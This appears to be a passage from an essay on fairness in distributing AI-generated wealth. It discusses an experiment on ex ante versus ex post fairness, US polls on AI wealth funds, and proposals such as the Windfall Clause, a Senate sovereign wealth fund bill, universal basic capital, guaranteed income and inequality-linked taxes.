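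There were 20 tickets, and the family with the winning one received $10. A computer allotted ten of them, in proportions that varied from round to round, and the subject allotted the other ten. If the computer gave all its tickets to Family A, a subject who wanted equal odds would give all of hers to Family B. She might then learn that the winning ticket was one of the ten she had allotted, though not which one, so Family B was certain to win if her allocation stood. The experimenters unexpectedly let her change it, and she could make the families' chances equal again by giving each of them five of her tickets.

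The main part of the experiment had 239 subjects and produced 478 pairs of choices, each with one choice before the news and one after. In 44.3% of the pairs, the subject first equalised the overall odds and then switched to an even split of her own tickets. In 17.2%, she equalised the overall odds and kept to that allocation, like Machina's mother, who refused to toss the coin again. Every other pattern was much less common.

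Experience made little difference. Subjects who had made only ordinary choices beforehand revised 68% of their allocations, while those who had already faced some choices after the news revised between 53% and 70%, depending on the group. Most subjects were also not indifferent between the allocations. In a separate test with 72 subjects, the experimenters offered to raise the prize from $10 to $15 if the subject gave all her tickets to the family she had favoured less. Subjects refused 47% of the time.

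Andreoni and colleagues call the even split "ex post fair", but one family still gets $10 and the other nothing. The subject has only replaced one fair lottery with another that takes account of the news. In a variant, subjects divided the prize money itself, and a coin toss determined whether their division or a preset one would apply. Similar reversals occurred there, so the reversals don't depend on the prize being indivisible.

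### Inconsistency or a stable rule

One interpretation is that these subjects are inconsistent. If someone gives all her tickets to Family B to make the odds even, but will split them evenly whenever one of them wins, Family A wins half the time with the computer's tickets and a quarter of the time with hers. Its overall chance is then 75%. If she cared about even odds and knew she would split the tickets later, she would want to commit to her first choice.

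On the other interpretation, she consistently follows the rule that when luck has put people in unequal positions, she should treat them equally in whatever remains to be decided. She balances all 20 tickets before the news, when any of them could win, and only her ten afterwards, when only those can win. A subject who followed this rule would want to stay free to revise. Many subjects described their reasoning this way, and one wrote of having "used the same logic" both times.

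To find out which interpretation was right, the experimenters asked 72 subjects whether they wanted to be bound by their choices or stay free to revise them. Subjects chose to be bound 40.6% of the time, chose to stay free 30.2% of the time, and were indifferent the rest of the time. This seems to favour the first interpretation, but the preference for being bound was strongest among subjects who had never revised earlier. They chose it more than 65% of the time, perhaps just to avoid entering their choices again. Subjects who had always switched from equal overall odds to an even split chose to be bound only 17% of the time and to stay free more than half the time.

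In another test, 46 subjects had to say in advance what to do with their tickets if the winning ticket turned out to be among them. Someone who wanted equal overall odds would have repeated her first allocation, which already determined who would get the prize for every possible winning ticket. But 57% of the plans were even splits, and only 16% kept the overall odds equal.

Andreoni and colleagues conclude that a stable rule explains most of the reversals, though some subjects did want protection from their later selves. The best evidence for a stable rule is the plans, because the subjects made them before the news could influence them. But a person can follow a rule consistently and still misunderstand its effects. None of the subjects remarked on the tension between their two choices, and some may never have worked out the overall odds. Andreoni and colleagues leave open how much people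 follow the rule because of such mistakes. An experiment could help settle this by telling people that their plan gives Family A a 75% chance and asking whether they still want it.

### What the reversals mean for AI agreements

The reversals suggest that people may accept a fair gamble over AI wealth now and reject its result later. The danger is that other people will stop accepting an agreement that lets the winner keep everything, whereas Forethought worried that the winner would break an agreement to share.

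The subjects in San Diego were more like voters or foreign governments watching an AI race than the companies or countries taking part. Losers have a selfish reason to reopen the terms and winners to refuse, so what everyone else thinks matters a great deal. Andreoni and colleagues don't know whether people with a direct stake would switch between standards as freely or settle on whichever one suited them.

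Suppose Ada and Ben race for 100, and the public approves because the odds are even. Afterwards, the public wants the winner to share equally. If it can enforce this whoever wins, Ada and Ben each get 50, and Fair Lottery has become Equal Split. But suppose Ada's government would protect her from having to share, while Ben's would not. Ada then gets 100 if she wins and 50 if Ben wins, so her expected share is 75 and his is 25. Although the race was fair and the correction well meant, the result favours the person whose winnings are harder to redistribute, just as the subjects' revisions favoured the family with the computer's tickets.

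People may also behave differently if they expect a correction later. Andreoni and colleagues give the example of health insurance. Selling everyone fairly priced cover while they are healthy gives them equal opportunities, but once some uninsured people fall ill, the public may want insurers to cover them at ordinary prices. If people expect that, they have less reason to buy insurance early. Similarly, a government that expects the winners of the AI race to rescue it may not negotiate a share of the gains now.

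How to draft an agreement depends partly on which interpretation is right. People who know they are inconsistent may welcome terms that nobody can reopen, while people following a stable rule may think such terms prevent them from doing what is fair. Ada and Ben could avoid much of this problem by agreeing now that the winner will pay the loser 40. Each would still have an expected share of 50, and the loser would have something when public sympathy shifted. This would be easier to defend later than a promise that the winner keeps everything.

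### Moral judgements as evidence

Philosophers often argue from intuitions about cases, and experiments can show how widely people share them. Brock and colleagues' results suggest that other people, like Diamond, value a "fair shake". But a common intuition can be mistaken, especially if people have overlooked something relevant, such as the overall odds.

The reversals make it even harder to settle the matter by counting how many people favour each view. The same people favoured equal overall odds before the news and an even split after it, so both sides can claim their support. An ex post egalitarian might say that people saw more clearly once they knew more, while an ex ante egalitarian might say that they forgot the chance Family A had already had. Andreoni and colleagues don't try to decide which choice is ethical, and we couldn't decide it by testing more people either.

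How people judge fairness can still matter within a moral theory. Rawls thought people should agree only to principles they could keep to afterwards, so evidence that they tend to abandon equal chances counts against relying on equal chances alone. But this evidence is fairly weak. The prizes were about $10, while an AI agreement might affect someone's whole life. Most of the evidence comes from students at two American universities, and few of those in San Diego considered themselves strongly conservative. Their choices don't show what the Kenyan families would have thought fair.

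### Polls on public stakes in AI companies

Polls cover a broader population, but their questions are about policies instead of chances and outcomes. The survey company Verasight ran its own poll of 1,690 American adults, the *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), on 18 and 19 June 2026. In it, 849 of them read that a senator had proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Of those who answered, 69% supported the proposal, including the 21% who supported it strongly.

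The other 841 read the same question with Senator Bernie Sanders named as the sponsor. He had introduced such a bill that month, as Tilo (2026) reports in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*. In this group, 64% were in support. With samples of this size, the five-point difference could be due to chance. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) puts support among Republicans at 59% when the question did not name Sanders and 48% when it did.

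These figures probably overstate how settled people's opinions are. The question offered no neutral answer, and it didn't mention costs or say what the fund would do with the money. When the same poll asked who should have the final say in safety disputes between AI companies and the government, 35% chose "I'm not sure".

Other polls suggest that people like the idea of sharing AI wealth, but the results depend on the options offered. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a separate survey, from early June, of about 1,000 adults who could select as many policies as they liked. The most popular, which 39.9% selected, was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay everyone a dividend. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about business, found that most groups preferred a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest respondents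 leaned towards options such as public ownership stakes.

The largest survey, described in CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 people and gave them arguments for and against. CSAIP warns that the most popular policies may not be the best. It does this research with the polling firm Blue Rose Research and also develops policies for sharing the gains from AI.

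Support for a public fund doesn't show which standard of fairness someone holds. An ex ante egalitarian might support it because everyone would have a stake before the winners are known, and an ex post egalitarian because it would reduce the eventual gap. Others might think that AI companies owe the public for its data, or might want the money. Some may support a fund because they dislike the companies. In the June poll, 37% said AI companies do more harm than good, while 27% said the opposite. A preference for cash over shares doesn't show which standard someone holds either, since both could be distributed equally.

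A pollster could learn more by asking people to compare two plans for giving away shares in two equally promising AI companies, exactly one of which will succeed. Under the first plan, everyone receives shares in the same company. Under the second, a random half of the population receives shares in one company and the rest receive shares in the other. The first plan resembles Shared Fate and the second resembles Fair Lottery, so people who judge only by prospects should have no preference, while those who want equal outcomes should choose the first.

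## AI wealth-sharing proposals judged by both standards

Someone who tells a pollster that the public should own part of AI companies could mean any of several arrangements. The main proposals differ in who pays, who receives, and how they handle uncertainty about which companies will succeed and how much AI will earn.

### A pledge on enormous profits

The Windfall Clause would commit the AI firms that sign it to give away part of any windfall. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest brackets like those of an income tax, based on a firm's profits as a share of gross world product, the world's total economic output. A firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of that output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%. It would agree to these percentages when it signed, but nobody would know the amount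 owed until the profits arrived.

The table applies the schedule to a world economy of $268 trillion in 2010 dollars, the figure O'Keefe and colleagues use for 2060. The third row is their own example. The last column divides the money among 10 billion people.

| Firm's annual profit | Share of world output | Amount owed | Share of profit owed | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0.07% | $0 | 0% | $0 |
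| $1 trillion | 0.4% | $7.3 billion | 0.7% | $0.73 |
| $5 trillion | 1.9% | $488 billion | 9.8% | $49 |
| $53.6 trillion | 20% | $18.2 trillion | 34% | $1,825 |

The clause therefore has no effect when profits are low and little effect unless they are extremely large. It also raises much less if the profits are spread across several firms. If ten firms made $500 billion each instead of one making $5 trillion, together they would owe about $23 billion, or 95% less. A firm could therefore reduce what it owes by splitting itself up, unless the clause counted related companies as one.

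If the money went equally to everyone, recipients would have equal prospects and outcomes, as in Shared Fate. But the owners would keep about 90% of a $5 trillion profit, so a large gap would remain between them and everyone else. The clause also doesn't specify who gets the money, so it doesn't guarantee equality even among recipients.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing would cost a firm little. For a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, the expected cost today is about $649 million, only around 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The cost is low because the firm will probably never have to pay, but for the same reason the promise is worth little to the people it is meant to help. Valued in the same way, it is worth about 8 cents to each of 8 billion people.

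The low expected cost also matters legally, because American courts judge corporate spending ex ante. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. They were a reasonable bet when Facebook granted them, even though that sum would have been absurd pay for running such a small company.

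A firm still needs a reason to sign a windfall clause. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) look for one using a model of a race in which safety slows firms down. Each firm chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and e is the firms' *enmity*, or how bad it is to lose to a rival compared with a disaster. If firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's best choice is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

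Suppose Δ is 0.2 and enmity, e, is 0.8, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. Now suppose the firms pledge half the prize to good causes and consider a donation only 20% as bad as a disaster. Losing then matters less, so effective enmity falls to 0.44 and the leader raises its safety level to 0.45. If winning safely and keeping everything is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.405, and its rival's rises from 0.05 to 0.225.

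This goes beyond the insurance argument, which gave a firm that was certain to win no reason to share. Here, even a leader that knows it will come first gains from the pledge, because the pledge makes a disaster less likely. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw when they learn each other's capabilities.

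However, the leader's reason for paying disappears once it has won safely. In the example, it would then have 0.9 if it paid and 1 if it didn't. Bova and colleagues also assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single firm could block it. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that firms might use accounting tricks or simply refuse to pay. They accept that a tax might be better overall. But they think it is easier to persuade a few firms than a political majority, and that a pledge can send money abroad more easily than most taxes.

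### Letting the world buy shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies develop AGI under government rules, and that people and governments worldwide be able to buy their shares. This model, *open global investment*, doesn't require anyone to give anything away. Bostrom thinks the current system is already fairly close to it. Alphabet, Meta and many suppliers of AI developers were publicly traded when he wrote, and Anthropic, then private, went public in November 2026.

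An investor's gain depends on how many shares she buys and how well the company does. Someone without savings gets nothing directly, however large the profits. For that person, market ownership resembles Fixed Winner, and both ex ante and ex post egalitarians would object, because she is in Ben's position whichever company succeeds.

Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives are worse. If the United States nationalised AGI and shared it equally among Americans, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it. The Gini coefficient of ownership would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He cites 0.89 for global wealth and estimates a higher 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership, because financial assets are more concentrated than other wealth.

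His estimate for stock is probably too low. If a fraction q of the population owns all the stock, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g, the figure for everyone is

G = 1 − q(1 − g)

If a fifth of the world's people owned stock and g were 0.8, G would be 0.96, the same as for the national project. Trammell and Patel put the figure for publicly traded stock at well over 0.9 within the United States alone, and in much of the world far fewer people own any.

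The comparison also doesn't account for the large share of the leading AI companies held by founders, employees and early investors, which may make ownership of those companies more concentrated than stock ownership in general. Neither figure includes taxes or the benefits of competition to customers. Bostrom thinks these would favour his model, but a national project could also charge low prices or send money abroad. On the other hand, he calculates the national project's figure on the generous assumption that every American would have an equal stake.

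An even more basic problem is that buying a share, unlike receiving one, brings very little expected gain. Someone who pays a fair price for $100 of stock has exchanged one asset for another. The same is true of the charities and public funds that Bostrom suggests could buy shares for the poor.

If the gains were astronomically large, a little generosity might be enough to provide for everyone. Bostrom imagines an owner of 1,000 galaxies who donates 0.1% of them, which would give everyone alive ten solar systems. He acknowledges that people might behave differently after such a transformation. Trammell and Ho (2026) write in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that they know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy.

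Bostrom wants governments to promise not to nationalise AGI companies or impose confiscatory taxes, and suggests placing data centres abroad to make seizure more difficult. The model's protections for investors might persuade rival countries to invest instead of racing, but they would also make it harder for a future government to share very large fortunes.

### Half the shares for the American public

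U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, giving a public fund half of each company. The tax would apply once a company took in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing hardware or advanced robotics. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, since each one's percentage stake would be halved.

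In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The table shows the dividend per person if the fund is worth half or twice as much, assuming a population of 342 million and ignoring running costs.

| Value of the fund | 5% of its value | Payment per person |
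|---|---|---|
| $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | about $510 |
| $7 trillion | $350 billion | about $1,020 |
| $14 trillion | $700 billion | about $2,050 |

The bill would not guarantee these payments. Congress would decide each year how much to spend, up to 5% of the fund's average value, and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead of cash payments. No payment could require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from the companies' dividends unless the fund's managers chose to sell. If dividends came to 1% of the companies' value instead of 5%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $205 per person.

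Sanders's office says that if the companies lose value, they will bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but people who had come to rely on the dividend would still lose income. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports a 2026 payment of $1,200.

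If Congress did pay equal dividends, the fund would resemble Shared Fate for the people who received them. It would own half of every large AI company, so nobody's payment would depend on which one did best. They would all have the same expected payment and receive the same amount, but they would all get less if AI proved less profitable than expected. The original owners would still hold the other half, so outcomes would remain very unequal between them and everyone else.

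The fund would also exclude people outside the United States, even though the bill justifies the tax by describing AI as a product of humanity's collective intelligence. If everyone alive shared the $350 billion equally, each would get about $42.

Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, called the plan "a war on building startups in America" and wrote that "asset seizure is evil", as Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes $7 Trillion AI Wealth Fund Bill*. The seizure objection is separate from the first and applies mainly to existing shareholders, since later founders would know about the tax in advance. If the public has a claim to the companies because they used its work, anyone who calls the tax seizure also needs to answer that claim.

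The objection about start-ups is stronger for future companies. A founder whose company grew just past $200 million in annual sales would lose half her shares, so she might prefer to stop at $199 million. Selling new shares would also become expensive, because the company would have to issue one share to the fund for every share sold to an investor. For each $1 billion raised this way, about $500 million in value would pass from the company's existing private owners to the fund, which would give companies a strong reason to borrow instead.

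The Center Square quotes critics who expect companies to move abroad. But according to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company that moved would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. This rule would not stop people from founding new companies elsewhere.

A seven-member commission would also vote the fund's shares and appoint company directors to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even if this reduced profit. This would give citizens some of the control they lack in Fixed Winner. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but a commission that did so might reduce the dividend.

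The bill had only one sponsor when BillTrack50 recorded its latest action, a referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Several rival plans exist, but most are vaguer. In June, Donald Trump spoke of giving the public a "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). But Schena found in July that Trump's administration had made little progress on a national wealth fund since he first raised the idea in February 2025. It had instead made 30 deals, worth $27 billion in total, with companies in other strategic industries, and had not reserved the income for any particular purpose.

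OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and might pay returns directly to them. It describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory", and Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that it does not specify where the fund's initial money would come from. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately suggested taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the companies issued new shares to pay the tax and the fund never sold any, it would own about 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27. This gradual transfer would avoid the sudden loss that the Senate bill imposes, but early payments would be small.

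By July 2026, OpenAI was also in preliminary talks about giving the government a 5% stake, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the plan would include other companies, but that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part. If the plan covered the same companies as the Senate bill, a 5% stake would be worth $700 billion, and a 5% dividend on that stake would pay about $100 per person.

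A public stake could also serve the companies' interests. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to become profitable. Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in whether to restrict the company's models. The Senate bill would forbid using the fund to rescue failing AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money.

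### Giving people their own shares

*Universal basic capital* means giving each person assets of her own, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. The government could buy the shares with tax revenue or make companies hand them over. Trammell and Ho compare this with other proposals by how much control each gives people over capital. With a basic income, citizens influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A public fund also gives their government a shareholder's vote. With universal basic capital, citizens can vote the shares themselves and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad.

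People could use cash payments to buy shares, so it isn't obvious that a government should choose for them. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons it should: people might save too little, concentrated ownership might threaten everyone else's political power, and a large fund might be able to make investments that small savers can't.

Universal basic capital resembles Shared Fate if everyone has the same holding and cannot sell it. Letting people pick the companies they invest in keeps opportunities equal but makes outcomes diverge, since some will choose badly. Letting them sell has a similar effect, as the Russian vouchers showed. A government could let people sell a limited part of their holding each year, which would help those who needed cash without leaving them with nothing later.

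The cost of giving people shares depends on when the government buys them. Giving 342 million Americans $1,000 of shares each would cost $342 billion. If the shares then rose tenfold, a government that had waited would have to spend $3.4 trillion to give people the same holdings. If they fell by half, waiting would have been cheaper, but people would also have less need for a share of AI wealth.

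Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) recommends a step in this direction. Some Americans already have government-backed capital accounts, which can hold only index funds. Anthropic would give more people these accounts and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies. Such stakes would be a better hedge than index funds for someone whose job AI threatens, but a worse one against a collapse in AI shares.

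### Skills and tools before the disruption

Shares are only one part of predistribution. Huang and Manning also want governments, development funds and companies to pay for AI training, reliable electricity and internet access, and perhaps a basic allocation of computing power for everyone. Their main American precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave veterans access to education, housing and business loans.

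These benefits do not rise and fall with AI profits as shares do. A worker's AI skills may be most valuable if AI is useful but still needs people to direct it. If AI can do all the work, profits may be vast while her skills are worth little. Shares are likely to do best in that case, so someone with both is better protected than someone with only one.

Predistribution can make opportunities more equal, and it satisfies an ex ante egalitarian to the extent that it also makes people's expected shares more equal. It does less to equalize outcomes, because two people with the same training and computing power can still end up with very different businesses. Computing power is also useless to someone without electricity, which is why Huang and Manning would fund both.

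One of their examples ties the benefit to a particular loss. A trucking company that wanted approval for driverless vehicles could contribute some of its shares to a public fund. Drivers would then receive shares in the companies replacing them and help finding new work. These benefits would reach people who were harmed, whereas an equal dividend would also go to people AI had made rich. But an illustrator whose clients switched to AI would get nothing, because no regulator had to approve the change.

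Huang and Manning think acting early avoids much of the political resistance to redistribution. That may be true of training, which few people oppose, but the reaction to the Senate bill suggests it isn't true of shares, even before most of the gains have arrived.

### A guaranteed income

A guaranteed income is the simplest way to give everyone something. The government pays each person a fixed amount, usually out of taxes, however AI turns out. This payment resembles Equal Split because it is the same for everyone in every state, though the rest of people's income can still vary. Suppose the winner of Fair Lottery must leave the loser with 20. Ada and Ben still have expected shares of 50 each, but one now ends up with 80 and the other with 20. With Fleurbaey's square roots, the lottery's equally distributed equivalent rises from 25 to 45, compared with 50 for Equal Split, so even this modest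 floor provides most of the benefit of equal shares.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argued that everyone alive should get some share of the gains. How much a guaranteed minimum could provide depends on the size of the economy. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so 5% of it would pay everyone about $730 a year, which is a supplement. If output grew tenfold, the same 5% would pay about $7,300, which many people could live on. If each country instead distributed 5% of its own current output, Americans would get about $4,600 each, and people in poor countries would get far less.

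Governments can promise people either a fixed sum or a fixed percentage of AI profits. A fixed sum protects recipients when profits are low, but other taxpayers then have to fund it, and when profits are vast, recipients fall further behind owners. A fixed percentage gives recipients some of the growth but pays less when profits are low.

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how productive AI would have to be for US public revenue from it to fund such payments. If the government captures about 15% of the capital income from AI, payments worth 5% of GDP require AI to be about 3.3 times as productive as today's automation on the tasks it can do. If the government captures a third, the requirement falls to 1.9 times. For payments worth 11% of GDP, the figures are 5.6 and 3.2. Raising the government's share further, even through full nationalisation, would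 lower the requirement much less. The model assumes that AI creates no new jobs or tasks, so it is a test of public finances and not a forecast.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026). At about 5% unemployment, Anthropic's framework recommends the capital accounts, training grants and insurance against lower wages. At 10%, it prioritizes more generous unemployment insurance. It turns to basic income, public wealth funds and other ways of sharing ownership only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* adds that, at that stage, payments would gradually depend less on people's former wages, and new revenue would come from taxing consumption, capital gains and the use of AI.

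This plan responds to outcomes but could miss some. Anthropic points out that people may keep their jobs while their pay gets worse, so governments should also watch wages and workers' share of national income. Even with full employment, a few owners could become vastly richer than everyone else, and an ex post egalitarian would want to address that inequality directly.

A basic income also depends on governments continuing to pay it, and some people fear that they will stop once they no longer need citizens' labour. Trammell and Ho consider this too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour employers don't value highly. But they understand why people might want firmer guarantees. The most extreme guarantee they discuss is giving citizens switches that could shut down some of the machines, which would preserve something like the ability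 to strike. They acknowledge that such switches would carry immense risks.

### Taxes that rise with inequality

A government could also decide now that taxes on the rich will rise automatically if inequality does. The economist Robert Shiller proposed such a rule in 2003 and called it inequality insurance. The government could use the revenue to make equal payments or help the poorest.

Suppose the rule requires the richer person to give the poorer person half of any gap above 40. If Ada wins 100 and Ben gets nothing, the gap exceeds the limit by 60, so Ada pays Ben 30 and they end up with 70 and 30. She keeps half of every further unit she earns, so she still has a reason to earn more. If Ada and Ben each already own half of a successful company, neither pays the other anything, however large the profits are.

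This is the proposal most directly aimed at ex post fairness. Its effect on expected shares depends on who is likely to win. If Ada and Ben had equal chances, their expected shares stay equal, and if Ada was certain to win, Ben's expected share rises from 0 to 30. But the rule leaves small gaps in place. If the company earned only 20, Ada could keep it all and Ben would have nothing.

Measurement is a serious problem. A tax based on income inequality could miss most of a founder's fortune, which may consist of shares she hasn't sold. A tax based on wealth would require valuing private companies, whose prices can change rapidly. The rate would also depend on what other people earn, so a surgeon might pay more tax because AI founders had become richer, even if her own income hadn't changed. And because each country measures its own inequality, the tax wouldn't reduce the gap between countries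 unless some of the money went abroad.

Owners would have a strong reason to leave, hide assets or lobby against the rule once it began to matter. Passing the rule early would help only if later governments found it hard to repeal.

### How the proposals compare

The table compares the main proposals in their basic forms.

| Proposal | Who pays and who receives | When people learn the amount | Low, moderate and vast profits | Ex ante | Ex post |
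|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Signatory firms pay for benefits worldwide | Percentages at signing, amount after profits arrive | Nothing, very little, a large sum | Small expected benefit if a windfall is unlikely | Owners keep most of the profit |
| Open global investment | Investors pay for their own shares | Stake at purchase, value later | Losses, gains, very large gains for shareholders | Unequal, and nothing for people without savings | Roughly follows existing wealth |
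| Senate bill | AI shareholders pay, people in the US receive | Stake at the start, payment each year | About $510, $1,020 and $2,050 in the examples above | Equal among Americans if Congress pays equally | The same, but a large gap with owners |
| Universal basic capital | Taxpayers or companies pay, citizens receive | Stake at the start, value later | Low, moderate and high returns | Equal if everyone gets the same stake | Equal only if people keep the same assets |
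| Predistribution of skills and tools | Governments, funds and firms pay, people with less access receive | Mostly before the gains arrive | Depends on whether AI still needs people | More equal opportunities | Results can differ widely |
| Guaranteed income | Taxpayers pay, residents receive | In advance | The same sum each time | Raises the lowest prospects | Prevents the worst outcomes, but leaves gaps above the floor |
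| Taxes tied to inequality | The rich pay, the public receives | Formula in advance, amount after inequality is known | Depends on how concentrated the gains are | Helps those who are unlikely to win | Directly limits gaps, if measured well |

### Setting the rule early and the amount later

Uncertainty about AI's economic effects favours rules that can adjust. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe the nature, timing and size of these effects as highly uncertain, and analyse several combinations of faster growth, greater inequality and job losses. A government that fixed every payment today would probably promise too much for some of these futures and too little for others. If it waited for the outcome, the winners might be able to refuse to share their gains. It could instead pass a binding formula now that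 makes payments depend on what happens.

Suppose Ada is certain to own the successful company, which is equally likely to earn 20, 100 or 1,000. The table shows what Ada and Ben would have under six rules.

| Rule | Low: 20 | Moderate: 100 | Vast: 1,000 | Ben's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada keeps everything | 20, 0 | 100, 0 | 1,000, 0 | 0 |
| Ben gets a floor of 10 | 10, 10 | 90, 10 | 990, 10 | 10 |
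| An equal fund owns half the company | 15, 5 | 75, 25 | 750, 250 | 93 |
| Ben gets half of any profit above 100 | 20, 0 | 100, 0 | 550, 450 | 150 |
| Ben gets half of any gap above 40 | 20, 0 | 70, 30 | 520, 480 | 170 |
| Ben gets the floor or his share of the fund, whichever is larger | 10, 10 | 75, 25 | 750, 250 | 95 |

The pledge on profits above 100 gives Ben a much larger expected amount than the fund does, but it gives him nothing in two of the three cases. With square-root utility, his expected utility is about 7.7 with the fund and 7.1 with the pledge, because the first few units do him so much good. Adding the floor to the fund raises his expected utility to 8.0 and costs Ada only 5, and only when profits are low.

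Ben would do best with both the floor and the tax on large gaps. He would get 10, 30 or 480, and his expected utility would be about 10.2. Ada would still have 520 in the best case. But if she would work much less hard for 520 than for 750, there might be less to share, and the fund could turn out better for both of them.

A floor is hardest to pay for when people are most likely to need it. In the low case, the floor takes half of Ada's 20. A government could save part of its revenue from good years, as Alaska uses its fund to support the state budget when oil prices fall. It could also use AI profits only for payments above the floor and fund the floor itself from general taxes, so that it would continue even if every AI company failed.

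For the part that rises with profits, the government could ask companies for *warrants*, which are rights to buy shares later at a price set now. A warrant to buy 10% of a $1 trillion company's existing shares at that valuation would be worth nothing if the company never grew. If the company reached $5 trillion, the government could pay $100 billion for shares worth $500 billion and distribute the difference. Shareholders would give up much less in bad outcomes than under the Senate bill, and new founders would know the terms before they took any risks. But warrants would not distribute the wealth AI companies had already created.

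Norway's oil policy is an example of a formula whose payments depend on the outcome. Huang and Manning describe how the government taxes oil at 78% and puts the money into a national fund. An AI company can move its researchers and software abroad, which an oil company can't do with an oil field, so several countries might have to agree on a minimum tax before a high rate would work.

No formula is completely binding, because a later government can repeal it. Putting shares in people's own accounts would make repeal harder, since the government would have to take back property that millions of voters could see they owned. Courts could enforce a contract with the companies. But neither would help much if an AI company became powerful enough to ignore the courts, so some of the transfer would have to happen before then.

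The formula must also specify who receives money. Suppose the American fund first paid each citizen $1,000 and then sent half of the rest abroad. At its estimated value of $7 trillion, people elsewhere would get about 50 cents each. At $14 trillion, Americans would receive about $1,520 each and everyone else about $23. The gains would have to be much larger for a rule like this to make a real difference to people in poor countries, but they would have a written claim before anyone knew how large the gains would be.
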